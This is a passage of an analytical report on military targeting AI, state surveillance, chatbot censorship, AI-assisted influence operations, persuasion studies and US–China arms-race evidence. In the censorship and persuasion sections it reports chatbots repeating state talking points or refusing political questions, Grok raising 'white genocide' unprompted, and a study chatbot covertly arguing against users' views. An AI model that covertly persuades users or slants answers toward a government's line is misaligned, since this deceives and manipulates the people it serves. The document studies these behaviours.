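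International law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security argues that the strike probably broke this rule, because the school was easy to identify and analysts had years to do so. But a war crime usually requires intent, and Just Security found no sign that anyone in the chain knew the building was a school. It considered a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. In September, a fact-finding mission working for the UN Human Rights Council went further, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

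Three missiles struck the compound. Investigators have not said publicly whether anyone looked at the damage from the first before the others arrived. If the launch plan fixed all three in advance, humans had control over the strike only before the first launch.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Minab concerned a building that people had wrongly classified. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, software proposed which individuals to kill.

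The main source is an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, based on interviews with six officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. At its peak, early in the war, it had marked about 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. A third tracked marked men and alerted the army when they entered their family homes.

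One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that pace, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers said the army had checked a sample by hand and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The rate also depended on the definition of a militant, which the officers said changed during the war.

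The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The army and the officers agree that the system existed and that a person checked its output, but they disagree about how much checking that person did. Only the army's records could settle this. The officers' accounts agree in detail, but the officers are anonymous, and Israel kept foreign journalists from working independently in Gaza for most of the war.

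Israel also uses some American technology in its operations. Five people told The Washington Post that both Israeli and American forces were using Maven in the war on Iran. That does not show that Israeli forces used it in Gaza. When a human-rights group asked Palantir about its work in Gaza, the company replied that the reports about it contained "numerous incorrect statements" (Palantir, 2025).

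### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Ukraine and Russia added autonomy to their small attack drones because of radio jamming. A pilot steers the drone by watching its video, and a jammer that cuts the link usually makes it miss. Engineers on both sides therefore added a small computer that can steer the drone through the last few hundred metres. The pilot selects a tank on the screen, and the computer stores its appearance and guides the drone to it even if the signal is lost.

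Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance of this kind raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Those figures come largely from the people who make and fly the drones, but an increase is plausible because jamming had been stopping most attacks. Ukraine also has unusually good material for training the software. Reuters reported that one Ukrainian system had stored about two million hours of drone footage by late 2024.

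With some drones, a person chooses the target and the computer only carries out the attack. Other drones may choose targets themselves. The makers of the Ukrainian Saker Scout told New Scientist in 2023 that it had attacked on its own on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian drone called the V2U, found a computing module from the American company Nvidia, and said the drone could search for and select targets itself. Wreckage can show that a drone had the hardware to recognise a vehicle, but not whether its operators let it choose one to attack. These claims may also reflect the interests of those making them, since a manufacturer wants its product to sound advanced and Ukraine wants to show its allies that Russia is getting around sanctions.

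Of all the military evidence, this comes closest to showing an arms race directly. Jamming by one side led the other to build drones that need less contact with a pilot, and engineers can date each response to within months. Both armies also responded to jamming by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam and which keep the pilot in control until impact. The cables limit range and snag on trees, so commanders who want longer range still have a reason to use more autonomous drones.

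### What the Chinese military is buying

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so researchers have no battlefield cases to study. They use procurement records instead, because parts of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, advertise publicly for suppliers.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024 and found that young private companies and universities were winning many of them alongside the large state arms makers. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an army can run them on a closed network without revealing what it does with them. It also avoids the dependence on one supplier that troubled the Americans with Claude.

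The state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle running on DeepSeek that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. That is about 200 scenarios a second, so the system can hardly have examined each one as a planner would. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built.

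Procurement records are good evidence that Chinese forces are adopting domestic open-weight models, but almost no evidence about who would decide to attack. A tender shows that a unit wanted a product and had permission to spend money on it, and a contract award shows that the unit chose a supplier. Neither shows that the product works, that soldiers use it, or that anyone would trust it to pick a target. The most sensitive purchases are also the least likely to appear in public records.

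### One model in two rival militaries

Chinese and American developers have both adapted Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta released openly. In June 2024, researchers from institutions that included the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a version of Llama they had trained further on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta called the project unauthorised when Reuters revealed it that November.

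Days later Meta made an exception to its licence for American defence agencies and their contractors. Scale AI, one of those contractors, announced Defense Llama, a version meant to help plan operations and study an adversary's weaknesses.

The Chinese researchers used an older Llama than the American company did, and neither announcement shows that soldiers used the result in an operation. ChatBIT was a small project by 2024 standards, and Meta pointed out that it was trained on very little data. Still, the episode shows that a licence cannot stop a rival from using an open model, and that an open release gives neither side much of a lead. Any advantage has to come from what each side adds, such as secret data, better sensors or officers who know when to distrust the output.

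### The four cases compared

| | What the system decides | Who approves | What outsiders can see | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Maven | Suggests and ranks targets, proposes weapons | Officers, after legal review | Demonstrations, official statements and leaks; the Minab findings remain secret | Law of war; Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons |
| Israel, Gaza | Marks people and buildings as possible targets | Intelligence officers and commanders; the time they take is disputed | Anonymous testimony and army denials | Law of war; secret internal orders |
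| Ukraine and Russia, drones | Steers to a chosen target; some models may choose their own | The pilot, before the final approach; possibly nobody for drones that search | Video, wreckage and makers' claims | Law of war; no treaty ban on autonomy |
| China | Unknown in combat; products cover planning and driving | People, according to official policy | Tenders, patents and research papers | Law of war; supports a narrow ban |

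The law of war applies to all these states. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people to verify targets, whatever tools they use. Ukraine, Russia and China have joined the protocol, and although the United States and Israel have not, lawyers widely regard the duty to verify targets as binding on every state.

Rules written specifically for AI are looser than official speeches suggest. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. It was also written for weapons, whereas Maven is planning software that gives its results to a person, so the directive barely applies to the problem at Minab. China's proposed ban covers only lethal weapons that act with no human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve on their own, so it would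 not cover a drone with an off switch.

### Why the error rates are mostly unknown

An error rate is the number of wrong targets attacked divided by the total number of targets attacked. The total is often public, at least roughly. To count the wrong targets, someone has to examine each site after the attack, and usually only the attackers can do that at scale.

The UN mission's findings on possible American war crimes concerned two strikes, in Minab and Lamerd. Two out of 13,500 is about 0.015%, which mostly reflects how few strikes outsiders have been able to investigate and so can't serve as an error rate. A case report can prove that a failure happened, and sometimes how, but not how often such failures happen. The Minab strike came to light because it killed so many children beside a base that satellites photograph regularly. A strike on a wrongly identified lorry on an empty road would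 leave much less evidence.

In tests that Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers in one American corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has improved since then, but the Pentagon has published no comparable results from Iran. Even a perfect score on such tests would not prevent a missile strike on a school that the database wrongly listed as a barracks.

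There is also no agreed human error rate to compare with. People make targeting mistakes without machine learning, as they did in 1999 when they used an out-of-date map and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer overall than human drivers. The same may turn out to be true of targeting, but the comparison works for cars because regulators collect crash reports and know how far the cars have driven. Even a lower error rate could mean more deaths if the software lets an army attack ten times as many targets. For example, if the rate fell from one error per 100 strikes to one per 200 while the number of strikes rose from 100 to 1,000, the expected number of mistakes would rise from one to five.

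Without naming a target or a source, militaries could publish how often reviewers reject the software's proposals. A very low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers aren't really checking, and a later audit of a random sample of approved targets could show which. None of the five militaries has published a rejection rate or audit results for its operations.

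## Deployed systems for surveillance, censorship and influence abroad

Software that ranks targets for an army can also rank people for a tax office or a police force. States kept files on their citizens long before AI, but they needed staff to read them. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. A language model can read millions of messages, forms and reports and summarise each person's file, so a state can now watch many more people with far fewer staff.

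### One technique under three sets of rules

A tax office looks for false claims, an intelligence service looks for terrorists, and the police in a one-party state look for dissidents. Each search can be lawful in the country that carries it out, and the software works in nearly the same way for all three. It gathers records and links those that belong to the same person, even when names are misspelt or phone numbers have changed. It then scores each person by how closely they resemble known cases or by a list of warning signs. A language model can summarise from the file why the person stands out, and an official decides what to do.

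| | Fraud detection | Counter-terrorism | Tracking dissidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Claims, payments, addresses | Calls, messages, travel | Messages, camera images, police files |
| Warning sign | Income that doesn't match a claim | Contact with suspects | Criticism, protest, contact with activists |
| Who can stop the search | Courts, auditors, data-protection regulators | Judges and legislators, often in secret | Usually only the authorities that ordered it |
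| What the person can do | Appeal against the decision | Little, as few learn of the search | Little or nothing |

One technical difference between detecting benefit fraud and detecting terrorists is that terrorists are much rarer. Suppose the software catches 99% of the guilty and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. If 2% of a million benefit claims are fraudulent, the software flags 19,800 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones, so about two flags in three are correct. If a country of 50 million people contains 500 terrorists, the software flags 495 of them along with about 500,000 innocent people, so about one flag in a thousand is correct.

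An agency that must justify each arrest to a judge has to do much more work before it can use the second list. A state that wants to frighten people can use it as it stands, because detaining an innocent person also frightens the neighbours.

According to leaked Chinese police documents that journalists published in 2019, a data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what the documents call "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. China's embassy in London called the documents fabricated. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app connected to the platform and found that its warning signs included using too much electricity and avoiding the neighbours.

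More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see what people ask ChatGPT. In 2025 it banned users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies and were using the model for targeted profiling. The model gave them only public information, according to IT Brew (2025), but much of the work of profiling is finding and combining such information. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. OpenAI took the reports as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

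### Surveillance by democracies

Democracies have misused the same techniques. The Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of fraud, and its software treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Officials wrongly accused about 26,000 parents, though not always because of the software, and demanded tens of thousands of euros from many of them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

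In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) spent years collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk to look for terrorists. A government oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the country. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The FBI has access to a database of messages that the NSA collects from foreigners abroad, which includes their conversations with Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had searched it improperly more than 278,000 times, including for information on people arrested at racial-justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

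A counter-terrorism search can also end up targeting people for their opinions. In 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That September, a federal judge ruled that the administration's policy of detaining and deporting foreign academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the Constitution.

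In each of these countries, a court, legislature or oversight board eventually objected in public, a check that the people flagged in Xinjiang could not rely on. But the objections often came years late, and the public learned of the phone programme only because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked it. Automation could make such leaks rarer, because a programme that needs ten analysts instead of thousands has fewer potential whistleblowers.

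### Police purchases and protest in China

Measuring whether surveillance reduces dissent is difficult because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect in China. According to ScienceBlog, they matched 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with local purchases of facial recognition, drawn from nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

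The economists compared each area with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences such as those between a rich coastal city and a poor inland one. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition. To test whether the purchases worked, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but is outside the police's control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more of the technology than in areas that had bought less.

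The unrest data come from a database built automatically from news reports, which is a weakness in a country that censors news. The database recorded about 1,300 episodes a year, whereas the Chinese sociologist Sun Liping estimated 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. If officials censored local news more heavily in places where police bought cameras, recorded unrest would fall there even if actual unrest did not. The results are therefore better evidence that the technology suppresses protest than of how many protests it prevents.

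Events since then suggest that surveillance has limits as a deterrent to protest. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police later used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of them. Such surveillance may deter a small local protest more than a large, sudden one in which each person expects to be one of thousands.

The most important finding for the contest between states is that companies which won police contracts went on to produce more software, for commercial customers as well as for the government, and were more likely to export. Police contracts bring income and access to huge collections of video, which companies can use to train their systems. Repression at home can therefore strengthen a state's AI industry, and a state that forbids it gives up that advantage. The advantage may be smaller for frontier models,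 which learn mostly from text and code.

### Who buys surveillance AI

The same economists then built a database of 1,636 facial recognition deals made between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136, according to *China is exporting its AI surveillance state*. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that China exported substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it, especially from China and after unrest at home.

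*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (Beraja 2023), an earlier version of the research, tested whether autocracies trade more with China in general or buy more facial recognition from every country. It found that autocracies were not more likely to import other advanced Chinese technologies, or facial recognition from the United States. Imports of Chinese facial recognition also were not already rising before the unrest began, which makes it more likely that the unrest prompted the purchases.

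The technology's effect on the countries that bought it is much less certain. Imports coincided with a broader decline in domestic institutions but may not have caused it, because a ruler who intends to weaken the courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan. Counting deals also gives a pilot project in one airport the same weight as a network that covers a capital city.

### The same question put to different models

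A state can also control what people learn, and chatbots have spread Chinese censorship to users whom China's rules don't cover. For its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the US agency NIST asked four Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5 politically sensitive questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and measured the average share of Communist Party talking points each model agreed with. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. One of DeepSeek's models scored about the same in Chinese. These scores can't be compared with those from NIST's first test of DeepSeek, which used a narrower set of questions.

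The score probably understates censorship through refusals, because a model that refuses to answer repeats no talking points. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured refusals by asking Chinese and American models 145 political questions in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%.

American models are not neutral either. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This may be unintentional, because models learn Chinese largely from text published in China, where censors have already removed much of the criticism. Filtered text can't fully explain the Chinese models' behaviour, though, since Pan and Xu found that they also censored more than American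 models in English. Their developers must also train them to follow China's rules.

Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's model hid key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that when the service asked the model about the killings of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, its answer mentioned international concern only vaguely and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

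Estonia's intelligence service and NIST both work for governments that see China as a rival or a threat, and both chose questions on which they expected Chinese models to do badly. NIST's score counts only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it doesn't measure whether American models repeat the US government's. In an even-handed test, every model would answer questions about the embarrassments of several governments, and people from several countries would judge the answers.

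### Russian and Iranian fronts

A state that doesn't control a chatbot can still use one to write propaganda under a false name. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two such campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, and said it had banned the accounts behind them.

The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The local people they hired wrote most of its original material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the work seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials, according to Antoniuk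 (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI linked the operators to an organisation that reportedly took over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or reprinted nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and the articles appeared more often after the war with the United States began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that one invented journalist, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but that Instagram's data placed his account in Iran. Antoniuk found that one outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million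 Facebook followers, while the batches of comments that ChatGPT wrote for social media drew few likes or replies.

The Russian and Iranian groups also used ChatGPT to write reports on their own work. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), the Russians' updates to their bosses revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A careful agency could avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI's reports therefore cover only operators who were careless or confident enough to use an American service.

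OpenAI also has its own interests. In June it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The evidence may well be sound, but an AI company benefits if the public associates criticism of AI with foreign propaganda.

Democracies also run covert campaigns. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts in the Philippines during the pandemic to turn people against China's Covid vaccine. Neither that operation nor Prigozhin's earlier ones needed language models. OpenAI thought the two campaigns of 2026 "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

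### How far AI can persuade

An article can be published without persuading anyone. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI changes people's minds, and their results seem to contradict each other.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, four of whom had been world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the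 charity.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people moved, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Among people recontacted five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

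The other experiment tested something closer to secret manipulation by a chatbot's owner. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and users noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler attempt would work.

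In one study, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

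The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved it by 0.034, roughly a tenth as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the conversation would have shifted 21% of voters and the stealth persuasion about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues put the gap down to rare openings and weak messages. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the people in the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned. Their figures make it possible to separate the two causes:

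average effect = extra share of people reached × effect on those reached

0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068

If the message had reached everyone, the average effect would have doubled to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Most of the gap therefore comes from the weakness of the message. The chatbot wrote about 54 words on basic income in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. We would expect a weaker effect from fewer words, given Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about volume, but people whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded.

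Timing also matters, because people answered the survey straight after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a passing remark. Among those with an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure, though these people may have differed in other ways.

The two experiments therefore agree more than they appear to. AI persuades well when someone sets out to argue with it, but people rarely do that in ordinary use. Iran's fake journalists also had to find readers, whereas the owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. That is a fair challenge to the more alarming predictions, but a successful covert campaign might also leave little trace, and a shift of one point could decide a close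 election.

An owner who pushed harder would risk being caught. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Neither experiment tested whether censorship is harder to notice, but it may be, because the user raises the subject and the model only has to leave something out. Someone who asks DeepSeek's model about the Uyghur camps, for example, may have no reason to look for another answer.

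## Measurements and surveys: is there an arms race?

Ukraine and Russia each redesigned their drones to counter the other's jammers. It is harder to tell whether the United States and China are building frontier AI in response to each other, because their companies would probably build it anyway.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began putting the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model has one equation for each state, as Smith (2020) sets out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*:

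dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. A state arms faster when its rival has more arms (k and l measure how strongly each state reacts). It arms more slowly as its own arms become a burden (a and b measure this effect). It may also have a standing grievance, measured by g and h, that makes it arm whatever its rival does.

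Suppose state A spends $100 billion a year and state B spends $80 billion. Both have a reaction of 0.5, a burden of 0.4 and a grievance of 6. After one year:

A's change = 0.5 × 80 − 0.4 × 100 + 6 = 6, so A spends 106

B's change = 0.5 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 + 6 = 24, so B spends 104

B has nearly caught up, which will make A spend more the next year. Spending grows without limit whenever the product of the two reactions exceeds the product of the two burdens (here 0.25 against 0.16). If both burdens were 0.6 instead, both states would settle at 60. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not think leaders were bound to behave this way.

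### What AI data would have to show

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914. The spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. But Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third. Similarly, American and Chinese companies could both have expanded because ChatGPT showed in 2022 that people wanted chatbots.

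AI data would meet the test for an arms race if they showed one side speeding up after the other did, by more than customer demand or cheaper technology could explain. The decisions to speed up would also have to come from governments, or from companies acting under their direction, and concern capabilities that one state could use against the other.

Researchers cannot yet estimate k and l statistically. There are only a few years of data on frontier AI, and a researcher who can choose among dollars, chips and test scores can probably find a combination that gives the expected answer. Smith finds little evidence of stable equations of this kind even with decades of military budgets. India and Pakistan were among the better cases, but the pattern broke down after 1997, at about the time both tested nuclear weapons. For AI, the most useful evidence is a decision by one government with a known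 date, followed by a response from the other that would be hard to explain otherwise.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, compares four counts of how often confrontations between states became wars.

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
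| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Michael Wallace's result was so stark largely because he split the two world wars into many pairs of states and counted each pair separately. He never published his measure of an arms race, which probably also counted build-ups by only one side. Paul Diehl's count avoided these problems but included only 13 races, too few to tell a real difference from chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample then tried several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. She found a link to war whichever measure and list she used, and removing the contested world-war cases made little difference.

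In the two largest counts, confrontations became wars about three times as often when they followed an arms race, though even then roughly three-quarters or more did not. It isn't clear that the arming caused the wars, because states also arm when they expect to fight. The counts are also based on soldiers, ships and budgets, so their percentages can't be applied to AI.

### Spending

Large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion in 2025 on data centres, computing and other infrastructure, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. The Pentagon's much smaller budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, as Transformer reports in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems such as drones and uncrewed ships, less than a twentieth of what the companies spent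 in 2025.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese investment in AI depends on which spending is counted. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of almost 12 to 1. That measure leaves out most Chinese state money and what large companies spend on their own data centres. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China's total capital spending on AI that year would be $84–98 billion, more than half of it from the government. The $300 billion is between three and four times that total.

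China's spending on chips is the best candidate for a reaction. In May 2024, 19 months after the United States restricted chip exports, China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) counts the fund among China's responses to American pressure. But it was China's third such fund, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the restrictions. The new fund was about two-thirds larger than the second. The American restrictions probably enlarged a programme that China would have continued anyway.

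### Compute

In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total computing performance in a dataset of large AI computing clusters from the research group Epoch AI, and China had about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs, so China's true share could be higher.

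China is mainly short of good chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, said that "money has never been the problem for us" and blamed the bans on advanced chips. China now designs and makes its own AI chips, while American designers rely mostly on factories in Taiwan. Chris McGuire, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argued that the total computing power each side can put together matters most. A country can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but only up to a point.

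### The capability gap

Measures of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from almost nothing to more than half a year.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes between two anonymous chatbots, from Stanford's AI Index | January 2024 | 9.3% |
| The same votes | February 2025 | 1.7% |
| Average lag on Epoch AI's index of test results | 2023–2025 | 7 months |
| NIST's tests of a DeepSeek model | April 2026 | About 8 months |
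| Raschka's comparison of the best open-weight model with American ones | December 2026 | 93 days |

Models win votes by giving pleasant answers to ordinary questions, which many can now do. Harder tests show larger differences between models. Results on public tests can also overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on similar questions, which is one reason NIST includes unpublished tests.

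A small gap between American and Chinese models does not show that the Chinese state is racing. Chinese developers can read American research and train their models on the outputs of American models, so they could stay a few months behind without any push from Beijing. A narrowing gap matters more for how Washington behaves, because officials who see their lead shrinking may decide to speed up AI development.

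### Secrecy

States in an arms race usually hide their work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. AI researchers have not stopped publishing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear race in AI, and China's Moonshot AI gives away the parameters of its best model.

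However, there are signs of increasing secrecy. The strongest American AI companies publish much less about their methods than they did before 2020. In 2025, American newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some of DeepSeek's staff had handed in their passports. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, warns in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American developers working closely with their government may stop releasing their most capable systems, leaving other countries unable to judge how close anyone is to building AI as capable as people. A rival might then interpret the silence as a sign of progress, as Flyorov did.

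### American chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, designed weaker versions to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the government blocked one of these, the H20. But after meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, and in January 2026 officials began to consider applications case by case.

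Under the arrangement, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Deliveries were still negligible in July even though more buyers had licences, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

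Beijing was also restricting imports of the chips. In August it let in the first H200s, for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, about 3% of what the big American companies spent on AI infrastructure in an average quarter of 2025. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped and gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

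The day before, the Commerce Department had closed another route around the controls, by which Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the rule also adds Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to the places for which exporters need licences. Reports conflict on when the rule takes effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November, citing the department, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms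 rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days.

The rule's timing had more to do with politics in Washington than with a race. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American investigators had been examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Trump's Treasury and Commerce secretaries had also argued over chip sales that month. No new Chinese model or weapon prompted the rule. The episode fits well with a school of thought that Smith describes, associated with the German scholar Dieter Senghaas, in which states arm mainly because of their own domestic politics.

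The H200 sales to China fit poorly with an all-out American race, but Beijing's reluctance to import the chips does not prove that it lacks ambition. A government planning for a long contest might accept weaker chips now so that its own chipmakers have customers.

### China's controls and the cycle of retaliation

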